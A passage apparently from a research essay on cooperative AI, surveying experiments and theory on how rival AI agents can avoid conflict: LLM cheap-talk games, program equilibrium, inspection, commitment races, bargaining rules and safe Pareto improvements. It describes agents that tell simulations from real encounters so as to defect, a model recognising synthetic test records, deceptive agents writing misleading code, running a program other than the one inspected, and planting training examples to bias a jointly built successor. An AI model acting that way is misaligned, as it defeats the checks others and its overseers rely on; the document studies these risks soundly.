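The agents may have refrained because they expected to be able to talk later, which would still be an effect of communication. Or the instructions about a public channel may have made the game seem more cooperative. The wording and format of a prompt can have a large effect on some models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports ten-round games with the attack game's payoffs, in which the same strategic character was described to the models in prose, a list or a table. Changing the format alone shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by only 1.

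Chupilkin checked that no single model accounted for the results, but did not test different wordings. A useful test would keep the instructions about messages but never deliver any messages. If war still fell by the same amount, reading the messages could not be the cause.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) avoids the timing problem by showing both messages before either agent acts. The study tested four small open models (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2) in four games, each described in six ways. For each of the 96 combinations, 100 pairs of agents played with messages and 100 without, making 19,200 pairs in all. Each pair was due to play ten rounds but didn't know when the game would end.

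The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced this rate from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. Behaviour became significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations and less steady in five, all of which described the game as a social or team situation.

Steady behaviour isn't necessarily peaceful, since two agents that attack each other every round are also steady. But one of the four games has exactly the same payoffs as the attack game, and in that game the agents did become more peaceful.

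| Outcome of a round | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 42.2% | 72.3% |
| One attacks | 32.7% | 19.5% |
| Both attack | 25.1% | 8.2% |

This is better evidence than Chupilkin's that messages can support restraint, though part of the effect may come from a quirk of small models. Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents switched between attacking and refraining every round. They behaved similarly in a game where one action was always better, so the switching was probably not a response to the other side. With messages, Qwen's rate of restraint in the attack game rose by 47 percentage points and Granite's by 27. Falcon and Gemma, which switched less often without messages, gained only about 10 points each.

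Lorè and colleagues also replayed recorded games, changing only the text just before each decision. For Qwen, a real message from the partner cut the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Unrelated facts, such as that grass is green, cut it by 7.4 points, but the same facts presented as a message from the partner raised it by 8.2 points. The content and apparent source of a message therefore both affected Qwen's choices, but some of the benefit came from just having extra text.

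The models in this study have only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and none was specially trained to reason. A broken promise could also do only limited damage, because the victim was still there in the next round. If an attack can eliminate the victim, the victim may not survive to learn from the broken promise.

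## Enforcing a pact through commitments the other side can inspect

Threatening to retaliate later does little to protect an agent that the first attack would destroy. If agents can read each other's decision procedures, each can make its restraint depend on the other's within a single encounter. This works without a third party to punish violations, even if the agents will never meet again.

Game theorists study this possibility with program games. Each player submits a computer program that chooses an action on the player's behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a combination of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different program.

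### Refraining only against an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that a very simple program can achieve a lot. In the attack game, this program would compare the other program's text with its own, then refrain from attacking if they are identical and attack if they differ.

If A and B both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program attacks, and A gets 1 at best. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual restraint is stable even in a game played only once. The payoffs are the same as before, and A would still gain 2 by attacking while B refrained, but A can't attack without changing its program, and B's program would then attack too.

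The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. In episode 49 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space would make two such programs attack each other. They would also attack if one used the rule "refrain if the programs match, otherwise attack" and the other used "attack if the programs differ, otherwise refrain", although the two rules mean the same thing.

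The agents on the server from the first section would fail the test because each has instructions to use a different programming language. Even if they passed, the next software update to one of them would end the pact. They could instead agree on the wording of a short module that controls attacks, and compare only that. This is practical for parties that can negotiate beforehand, but it doesn't help agents whose developers have never spoken.

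### Proving that the other side will refrain

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. Its program, FairBot, attacks unless it can prove from the other program's code that the other will not attack it.

When two FairBots meet, each searches for a proof about a program that is searching for a proof about it. Both searches succeed, though this isn't obvious. It follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement.

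The statement here is "both programs refrain". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other refrains and so would refrain too, making the statement true. Reading the two programs is enough to prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, the statement then has a proof, so both programs find one and refrain.

This argument works only when the formal system can show that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, so it can't be used to prove just anything. A formal system usually can't show this, but it can here because the programs act on the proof. Two agents that each expect an attack will both attack, but two FairBots avoid this outcome because each searches for a proof that the other will hold back and attacks only if it finds none.

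Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or somewhat different rules of proof. A FairBot never refrains from attacking an agent that attacks it, as long as its rules don't allow it to prove something false. A practical version would check every proof up to some maximum length, and Löb's theorem still applies if that maximum is large enough.

FairBot also refrains from attacking a program that never attacks. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, because attacking would score higher, and they designed a second program, PrudentBot, that attacks such an opponent but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. For a non-aggression pact, FairBot's behaviour seems preferable, because an agent like PrudentBot endangers harmless programs whose designers didn't think to make them retaliate.

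### Simulating the other side

An agent could also simulate the other agent's program to predict what it will do. But if both agents do this, each simulation starts another, and the process never ends. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that, with some small probability, refrains from attacking without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same.

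Suppose this probability is 0.05. When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that has a 5% chance of stopping at every step. The program that stops the chain refrains. The program simulating it copies that choice, and so does each earlier program, back to the one in the real encounter. Both therefore always refrain, and each gets 3.

An agent that always attacks faces an opponent that refrains 5% of the time and attacks the other 95%. Its expected payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, much less than the 3 it would have got with the peaceful program. Attacking half the time would earn it about 2.34, still less than 3.

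A smaller probability of refraining outright gives better protection but requires longer chains.

| Chance of refraining outright | An attacker gets | Its opponent gets | Average simulations when two such programs meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat. The chain of simulations works like a repeated game inside a single encounter, and the chance that it continues serves as the discount factor. Tit for tat needs a discount factor of at least two thirds in the attack game, so the chance of refraining outright can't be more than one third. If it were higher, an agent would gain by attacking occasionally.

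Simulation has two advantages over proof. It treats two programs the same if they behave the same, however they are written. It also works on programs that nobody understands. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas running the network is straightforward.

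But the method fails if an agent can tell a simulation from the real encounter, because it can then refrain from attacking in the simulation and attack in reality. Against the program with a probability of 0.05, the agent gains from doing this once it recognises about 47% of simulations, provided it never mistakes the real encounter for a simulation. Cooper and colleagues design their programs so that a simulated program can't tell it is being simulated. This is easy with a short program but harder with a language model, which may notice small signs that a situation is artificial. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, Mythos 5 often recognised synthetic records.

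With three agents, if each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, can also fail. If the Go agent simulates the TypeScript agent and finds that it attacks, the Go agent can't determine whether the TypeScript agent started the fight or was retaliating against the Rust agent, and therefore which one to punish.

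Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs share. The list sets the length of the chain in advance, and each simulated program receives a shorter version of it, so a program can simulate several opponents and still finish. Agents could produce such a list by combining secret numbers, as in the lottery described earlier. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that exact copying can.

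### Why bad outcomes also become stable

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which is game theorists' term for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. For any combination of average payoffs that the players could produce by each choosing an action, possibly at random, some program equilibrium yields those payoffs if every player gets at least as much as it could secure while the others tried to minimize its payoff.

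In the attack game, an agent can always guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by attacking. Mutual restraint gives each agent more than that, 3, so it is stable. Mutual attack is also stable, because if B's program always attacks, A can't get more than 1 with any program.

Very unequal outcomes can also be stable. Suppose both agents submit a program under which B always refrains and A attacks 60% of the time, and which always attacks if the other agent submits a different program. A gets an average of 4.2 and B gets 1.2. B has no reason to switch, because any other program would bring it at most 1. Such a pact would be closer to extortion than to peace, even though each side could inspect the other's program and confirm that it worked as described.

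In the shared-resource example, programs that fight unless they get an agreed split can stabilise any split that gives A between 50 and 70. Inspection makes each of these deals enforceable but doesn't determine which one the agents reach. If their demands were incompatible, the programs would still fight, however easy they were to read. An agent that expects this has a reason to commit to its demand first.

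### Revealing a secret only to a committed party

The programs described so far deal with agents that know each other's strength. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to agents with private information. In the paper's main example, two countries dispute a territory. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is weak or strong, or which of two places is the second's weak point. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also discover the weak point, which the first country could then attack by surprise. The second country may therefore refuse inspection even if its army is strong, and end up in a war that inspection would have prevented.

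The same could happen to the strong version of B in the earlier private-information example. It expects 60 from fighting and could get up to 80 from a settlement. If an inspection exposed a flaw that A could use to reduce B's payoff by 25, even the best settlement would leave B with 55, so B would rather fight than open its logs.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that reads the other players' devices, then determines which of those players will see its owner's secrets and what action its owner will take. In the peaceful equilibrium, every device reveals its owner's secrets to players that have submitted the agreed device and carries out the agreed deal. A player with any other device learns nothing from the rest and faces punishment. B can therefore show its logs to A, knowing that A's device already prevents A from using the flaw.

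Their theorem shows that any outcome can be stable as long as each player gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it without revealing their secrets. These outcomes include ones in which nobody fights. This removes private information as a cause of fighting, even where an agent can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness.

The assumptions are demanding, starting with the requirement that each device bind its owner and be able to read the other devices. Players can withhold private information but can't falsify it. They must start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, which excludes the overconfidence that language models showed in debates, and they must share a trustworthy source of random numbers. Even if all this holds, they still have to settle on one deal out of many. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's AI systems nor human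 institutions can make commitments or be transparent to the degree required, and present their result as an ideal to work towards.

They also describe a program that does the same job as the device without requiring the other programs to be exact copies. Like Oesterheld's, it sometimes cooperates outright and otherwise checks what the other programs do. Because it sometimes cooperates without checking, another program can gain a small amount by cheating. If the probability of cooperating outright is 0.05, their formula limits that gain to about 11% of the largest payoff in the game. At 0.01, the limit is about 2%.

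### Language models in open-source games

Until recently, programs were poor at analysing one another. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which attempts to analyse opponents' code failed so badly that the three best programs ignored the code and acted at random. Language models can read code, so researchers can now test whether these theories work outside mathematics.

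Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They also tested versions with the comments and class names removed, and versions with every name replaced by a meaningless string, to stop the models from relying on familiar names.

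| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The models clearly understood much of the code, and newer ones would probably do better. But o4-mini's best score still included about 29 mistakes across 239 programs, and models made more mistakes with programs that used chance, as Oesterheld's does. The strategies came from a public research library, so nobody wrote them to deceive a reader. The question was also easier than the one a party to a pact has to answer, which is how a program will behave towards that party.

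In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for a repeated game with the attack game's payoffs. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds. The agents could study the opponent's previous program before writing their next one, and the programs could read each other's current code while they ran. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

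The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not do much better than the agents they faced. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. Populations made up of either cooperative or deceptive agents were stable. In a second game, where players moved around a grid collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their payoff drove out the other two types.

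These results support program equilibrium less than they might seem to. The programs did most of their code-reading in the first stage. In the game with the attack game's payoffs, they became simpler and closer to tit for tat, reacting to what the opponent had done in earlier rounds. The cooperation therefore seems to have come mainly from repeated play. A better test of inspection would give each pair of programs a single round, so that neither could respond to the other's earlier moves.

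Glass tested strategies written in ordinary language. In each encounter, one side read the other's strategy, then chose whether to split a sum with the other side or take all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 judged what each of nine strategies would do when paired with every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. Two other models judged the same pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus on 78.

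A strategy that shares only with those that would share with it scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking 40.4, the two lowest results. The game favored cooperation, though, because sharing gave the recipient about five times as much value as the giver lost. In the attack game, by contrast, an agent that refrains gives up 2 to raise a restrained opponent's payoff by 3. A population in which everyone takes was still an equilibrium, as expected from the folk theorem.

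The winning strategy is circular in the same way as two FairBots. If each side shares only when the other would, it is consistent for both to share or for both to take. Glass found that the judge chose sharing, and attributes this to the judge rather than the strategies. Rival agents may have no common judge, and two that interpret the same text differently could end up fighting. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter also blocked eight of the encounters, all involving the same harmless strategy. A pact that mentions deleting files and killing processes could trigger such a filter more easily.

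### Reading a neural network's policy

In all these experiments, agents inspected the text that determined what happened. But the code that runs a deployed language model is short and reveals little about how the model will behave. The same code could run a peaceful model or an aggressive one, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the computations inside a network do. To verify a pact this way, they would have to show that no input leads the agent to attack a partner that is keeping the pact. Finding an aggressive plan would be strong evidence against an agent, but failing to find one proves little while much of the network remains unexplained. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

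Simulating a network doesn't require understanding it, but one side must let the other run its network. Few developers would give a rival their model's parameters. Inspection can also reveal the secrets that an agent is bargaining over. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box. The copies could read each other's full code but report only the decisions of their devices. If a copy tried to send out anything that the other agent's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete everything inside it.

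A more modest approach is to make a commitment that doesn't depend on any agent's neural network. If only a permissions system can delete files on the server, as suggested earlier, that system can be a short program that all three agents can read. The commitment would then hold whatever the agents were thinking, because only the program could act on the files. This covers only the rights that the program controls, so it would not stop an agent from flooding a rival's network connection from another machine.

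### Checking that the inspected program is the one running

An agent could show a peaceful program and run a different one. Suppose B does this, and A's check detects the switch with probability *d*, in time for A to attack as well. B then gets an average of 5 − 4*d* by cheating and 3 by being honest, so a check that catches half of all switches is enough to deter B. If a surprise attack gave B 20 instead of 5, the check would have to catch about nine in ten.

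Trusted hardware can let the other side check which software an agent is running. A protected part of a chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The other side compares this fingerprint with that of the program it has inspected. The other side has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to an owner who can take it apart. Even a perfect chip shows only which software is running on it, and the principal may have another agent on an ordinary machine.

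The fingerprint must also cover everything that steers the agent. If an agent takes orders while it runs, its principal can order a peaceful agent to attack without changing its parameters. The other side would have to inspect the agent's standing instructions and know which later messages it will obey.

A pact's duration creates a similar problem. In a program game, the players submit their programs, which act immediately. A real pact may last for weeks, during which an operator may want to fix a fault or install a new model. The hardware could refuse any update that the other party hasn't approved, but that would let the other party block repairs. It could instead announce each update a day before it takes effect, which would give the other party time to inspect the new version.

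A commitment that a principal can't override is also dangerous, because people need to be able to stop an agent that goes wrong. They can still do so if the commitment restricts only the agent's means of attack. The principal could then switch its own agent off at any time, but could not order it to delete a rival's files.

### Building a successor together

If two agents can't understand each other's workings, they could jointly build a third agent that both understand, like the treaty-keeping successor that Clifton and colleagues propose. Each side would watch the other's contribution during construction, and both would then give the new agent the resources they might have used to fight.

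The handover itself could start a fight. Suppose again that A has 6 running copies to B's 4, which gives it a 0.6 chance of winning. If A handed over the computing power for all 6 first, it would have no chance of winning a fight with B. If the two took turns handing over the computing power for one copy at a time, A's first step would lower its chance only from 0.60 to 0.56, and A could stop as soon as B didn't hand over its share in return.

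If the successor is a neural network, the two sides can watch its training and still not know what it has learned. One side could slip in training examples that later make the successor favour it, and the other might not notice. Joint construction is therefore safest for something simple, such as the short program that controls deletion on the server. The builders must also decide what the successor will do with the disputed resource. In the shared-resource example, both sides would prefer either a successor that gives A 51 or one that gives A 69 over a fight, but they would disagree about which to build.

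## Settling who gets what when demands clash

Agents that can bind themselves can uphold almost any division of a resource, but they first have to agree on one. This ability can make agreement harder, because an agent can also bind itself to a demand that the other side won't accept.

### Rival ideas of a fair division

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among deals. Take each side's gain over what it would get without a deal, multiply the two gains, and pick the deal with the largest product. In the shared-resource example, fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so if A's share is *x*, A gains *x* − 50 and B gains 70 − *x*. The product is:

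(*x* − 50)(70 − *x*) = 100 − (*x* − 60)²

This is largest when *x* = 60, so the Nash bargaining solution gives A 60 and B 40. Each side gets its fight value plus half of the 20 they save by not fighting.

The rule rewards strength, so A would get 90 if its chance of winning were 0.9 instead of 0.6. B may reply that being good at seizing things gives A no right to them, and that equal shares are fair. If A insists on 60 and B on 50, their demands add up to 110, and a fight leaves A with 50 and B with 30. A loses nothing by refusing B's terms, since it gets 50 either way. B loses 10 by refusing A's terms, but it may already have bound itself to refuse them.

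Agents that agree to start from their fight values can still disagree about which rule to use. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard rule, gives each side a gain proportional to the most it could gain from any acceptable deal. In the example each could gain at most 20, so this rule also gives 60 and 40. Suppose the operator forbids deals that give B more than 40, but the winner of a fight would still take everything. Nash's rule still gives B 40. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B could now gain at most 10 and A still 20, so A's gain should be twice B's, which gives A 63.3 and B 36.7. If each agent insisted on the rule that favoured it, they would fight over a difference of 3.3 units.

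It's hard to call either agent unreasonable, because each rule has a desirable property that the other lacks. Under Nash's rule, removing options that wouldn't have been picked anyway doesn't change the result. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, nobody ends up worse off when there is more to divide. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that disagreements over which rule to use can wreck cooperation even when everyone's payoffs are fully transparent, so letting the agents inspect each other would not be enough.

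### Learning agents with different standards

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when separately trained agents have to share a benefit. In the simplest of their games, two players gain only if they choose the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, which is the higher total, and the other gives them 2 each, which is more equal. Nash's rule recommends tossing a coin between the two options, which gives the players averages of 3 and 1.5.

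They used two learning methods known for producing cooperation. The first accounts for how the other player is learning. The second is a form of tit for tat that cooperates according to a chosen standard of fairness and punishes departures from it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In games with several ways to share the benefit, the agents did slightly worse when they had learned the same standard and much worse when they had learned different ones.

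Some agents also mistook a different standard of fairness for cheating. In one game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They earned the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but this favoured one of them. An agent that cared about equality sometimes took a coin alone to even things up, and an agent that cared only about the total could read this as defection and punish it. Agents with a non-aggression pact could likewise treat an honest disagreement about shares as a breach.

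Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of standards instead of just one. An agent that found the other following a different standard picked again from its own list, and it punished only behaviour that none of its standards could explain. In the simplest game, coordination failed only when the two lists had nothing in common.

But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If A would accept either Nash's rule or equal shares, and B accepts only equal shares, they settle on equal shares and A gets 50. Had B been flexible, A would have done better by accepting only Nash's rule. Each agent therefore has a reason to insist on its preferred rule, and if both do, they fight. The experiments also assumed that the agents knew each other's rewards, so disagreements in practice are likely to be harder to diagnose.

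### Commitment races

An agent that can bind itself has a further reason to be inflexible early. In the earlier example of miscoordination, A could commit to accepting no less than 65 and B to no less than 45. If only one commits, the other will accept its demand. If both wait, they settle on 60 and 40.

| | B waits | B commits to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| **A commits to 65** | 65, 35 | 50, 30 |

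A gains 5 by committing if B waits, but loses 5 if B commits too. This is the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. In one equilibrium only A commits, in another only B does, and in the third each commits with probability one half, so they fight a quarter of the time.

Greedier demands make fights much more likely. If A demanded 69 and B demanded 49, an agent that gave way would get only 1 more than it would by fighting. In the equilibrium for those demands, each agent commits 90% of the time, so 81% of encounters end in a fight.

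*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents that care only about the consequences of their actions will want to commit as soon as possible. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards. They threaten others whenever it seems likely to work, and they give in to credible threats because they don't care how those threats arose. An agent wins the race if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, even if the winner commits later in time.

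The danger is that agents will commit before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and fight an all-out war.

One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and choose a wiser commitment. Kokotajlo replies that they have to commit early, when they know less than they will later, because waiting lets the other side go first. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AGI could bind itself by changing its own code, that others might find such a commitment easier to believe, and that victims might find it harder to retaliate. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held,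 and supports them with argument rather than evidence.

A commitment influences the other side only if the other side sees it in time. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written by DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying such a step takes time, both may take it before either learns that the other has. The operator of a shared server could reduce this danger by publishing commitments immediately and letting agents withdraw them for an hour. Each agent might then hold out for the other to withdraw, but both would at least know that their demands clashed.

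### Bargaining before the bargaining starts

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) gives a fuller account of how such agents might reach a deal or fail to. As in a program game, each agent eventually commits to a program that acts for it. The model divides the encounter into the time before both agents know each other's chosen program and the time after.

After that moment, the programs report their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. Bargaining ends when the demands are compatible or when both sides have committed to incompatible demands. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other will eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half.

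Before that moment, each agent can bind itself, control what it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. It could bind itself only partly, by handing its decisions to a successor that follows a particular theory of rational choice or by adopting a published rule that it will bargain impartially, and settle its exact demand later. Such partial commitments could ease some of the pressure in a race to commit, because an agent can rule out giving in to bullying before it has defined a fair share.

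An agent may also choose not to learn what the other has committed to. Suppose A wants to use a careful program that would settle on 60, but can't yet prove that it will. If B commits to 49 in the meantime and A finds out, A does best to accept 51. If A has visibly cut itself off from such news, B knows that A would still demand 60. Committing to 49 would then lead to a fight, which gives B 30 instead of the 40 it would get from a deal, so B has no reason to commit. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, because B might cut itself off too, and then neither can adjust to the other.

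The model doesn't assume that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. To reach one, agents usually need accurate expectations about each other, which agents from separate developers may not have if they meet only once. Two agents with different standards could easily demand 60 and 50, for example. These demands are not an equilibrium, since B would gain 10 by asking for 40 instead, so a theory that allowed only equilibria would leave out this kind of fight.

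DiGiovanni makes other assumptions that matter in practice: all commitments are fully credible, there are only two agents, neither has private information, and the choices of human developers play no part. The model provides a way to study which commitments would help, but it does not yet predict how often agents will fight.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

B could discourage greedy demands without refusing all of them. Suppose B considers 60 a fair share for A, and A demands 68. If B accepts with probability *p* and otherwise fights, A gets an average of 50 + 18*p*. If *p* is at most 10/18, or about 56%, A gets no more on average than the 60 it could have had by asking for a fair share.

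| A demands | Highest chance that B accepts | B's average payoff | B's payoff if it always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 83% | 36.7 | 38 |
| 65 | 67% | 33.3 | 35 |
| 68 | 56% | 31.1 | 32 |
| 70 | 50% | 30.0 | 30 |

Unlike a flat refusal, this approach doesn't turn every honest disagreement into a fight. If A sincerely believes that 65 is fair, the two still reach a deal two thirds of the time. Fights are rare when the disagreement is small and become more common as it grows.

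The rule works only if A expects B to follow it. Once A has demanded 68, B would get 32 by accepting and 30 by fighting, so B is tempted to accept every time. B therefore has to commit to the rule in advance, perhaps through a program that A can inspect. But A may have already committed to demanding 68 before it sees the program.

B also needs to know how well A would do in a fight. If A would actually get 55 from fighting, a demand of 68 that B accepts 56% of the time brings A about 62 on average, so A gains by being greedy. To prevent this, B would have to accept no more than 38% of the time.

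The rule doesn't help if B insists on equal shares. A fair offer would then be worth 50 to A, the same as fighting, so any chance of getting more would make a higher demand profitable. B would have to refuse every demand above 50, which brings back the original fight. If B thought 55 was a fair share for A, it could accept a demand for 60 half the time. Partial refusal helps agents whose standards of fairness leave both sides something to gain. It still leads to some fights, which could be disastrous if a single fight destroys a great deal.

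### Making a clash less damaging

Another approach is to change what happens when the agents fail to agree, without resolving the disagreement. Instead of fighting, A and B could use the lottery described earlier, which has the same odds as the fight and is worth 60 to A and 40 to B.

But if failure becomes less harmful, the agents have less reason to compromise. In the commitment game above, suppose the agents replace the fight with a limited contest that takes 4 from each agent's payoff instead of 10. When both commit, they get 56 and 36, which is more than either would get by giving way. Both therefore always commit, and every encounter ends in a contest.

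| What happens when demands clash | How often they clash | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fight that costs each side 10 | 25% | 57.5 | 37.5 |
| A contest that costs each side 4 | 100% | 56 | 36 |
| The same contest, but both bargain as if it cost 10 | 25% | 59 | 39 |
| A free lottery, but both bargain as if it cost 10 | 25% | 60 | 40 |

The limited contest on its own leaves both agents worse off, although each clash does less damage. Both benefit if they keep the same demands and change only what follows a clash. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves each side at least as well off however the original bargaining would have gone. The agents still make any deal they would have made, but replace any fight with something less harmful.

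Such a change is attractive because the agents don't have to agree about fairness first. DiGiovanni's agenda also emphasises that it doesn't shift bargaining power from one side to the other, so an agent that would have got a good deal by default still gets it.

Each agent will be tempted to cheat by committing more often now that clashes are less damaging. If B keeps committing half the time, as though a clash still meant a loss of 10, A can commit every time and average 62.5 with the free lottery instead of 60. B's average then falls to 37.5, as low as when the agents still fought. B should therefore agree to the lottery only if it can check that A's demands don't depend on the lottery. Agents might manage this by fixing their bargaining programs first and adding the lottery afterwards.

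They also have to agree on the odds of the lottery. A may hold out for a 0.65 chance of winning while B insists that A's chance be 0.55, which recreates the original dispute. DiGiovanni acknowledges in his agenda that agents, or the people supervising them, might lock in commitments that rule out these improvements. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, he describes plans to test models for this tendency.

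### A guaranteed minimum through renegotiation

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) addresses how to choose among improvements. The programs bargain as usual, then renegotiate if the result is bad for both. Each program has a list of outcomes it would accept instead, and if the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome that appears on both.

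Suppose the operator allows only three deals, which give A 55, 60 or 65, and A has locked in a demand for 65 and B a demand for 45. A's worst deal gives it 55, and B's worst gives it 35. A adds to its list every outcome that gives B exactly 35 and A at least 55. B adds every outcome that gives A exactly 55 and B at least 35. The lists now share one outcome, worth 55 to A and 35 to B. The agents could reach it by tossing a coin between the 60–40 deal and a fight, which would halve how often they fight.

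A's additions don't reward B for being stubborn, because they never give B more than it would get from its worst deal. If A also offered to settle for 60 and 40, B might harden its position to get that offer. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each side can secure at least its payoff from its least preferred efficient agreement, and prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more because of this incentive to hold out. An agreement is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

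In the original shared-resource example, the guarantee adds nothing. A and B can divide the resource in any proportion, so A's least preferred agreement gives it 0, while fighting gives it 50. The guarantee matters when fighting is worse than complete surrender. If a fight cost each side 80, it would be worth −20 to A and −40 to B, and renegotiation would guarantee that neither got less than 0. Renegotiation therefore protects best against the most destructive conflicts and does little about ordinary ones.

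The proof assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, can bind themselves to programs that respond to each other's code, and share a rule for choosing when their lists overlap in several places. Each must also believe that the other won't respond to a longer list by bargaining harder. This last assumption is doubtful, because B might sometimes gain by shortening its list when A lengthens its own. A could lengthen its list only for opponents that don't do this, but it isn't yet clear that this repairs the proof.

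### A pact is different from payment under threat

Suppose a third agent, C, has no claim to anything B holds but can delete files worth 40 to B. C would lose 5 and gain nothing by deleting them. C demands 30 to leave the files alone. Both agents would prefer B paying to C carrying out the threat, so the payment lies inside a bargaining range, just like a fair settlement between A and B.

A and C would respond differently if B refused to pay. If A expects less than 50 from a deal, it has a reason to fight even if no one will ever pay it to stop. C would gain nothing from deleting the files and would lose 5, so it would have no reason to make the threat if it knew that B would never pay. A firm policy of refusal can therefore protect B from C, but it would lead to a fight with A.

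A rule for fair division can hide this difference. If B treats the threatened attack as the outcome without a deal, Nash's rule maximises (*t* + 5)(40 − *t*), where *t* is the payment, so B pays 17.5. If B instead starts from what each would have had without C's threat, it owes nothing. Before agents adopt a bargaining rule, they need to agree that threats made only to extract payment don't count towards the starting point.

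A pact also has to end the threat of attack. If C can keep returning with the same demand, three payments of 17.5 will cost B more than the files are worth. In a non-aggression pact with a transfer, both sides agree not to attack, so a later attack is a breach.

In practice, B may not be able to tell A from C. C could pretend to want the files, or its developer could make it spiteful enough to enjoy deleting them. If B always refuses, some agents like C will carry out their threats, by mistake or to impress others.

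Surrogate goals are meant to limit the damage when this happens. B's owner gives B a worthless dummy file and makes B value it as much as the real files. C can now threaten the dummy file and expect the same response. If B refuses and C carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing instead of 40. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

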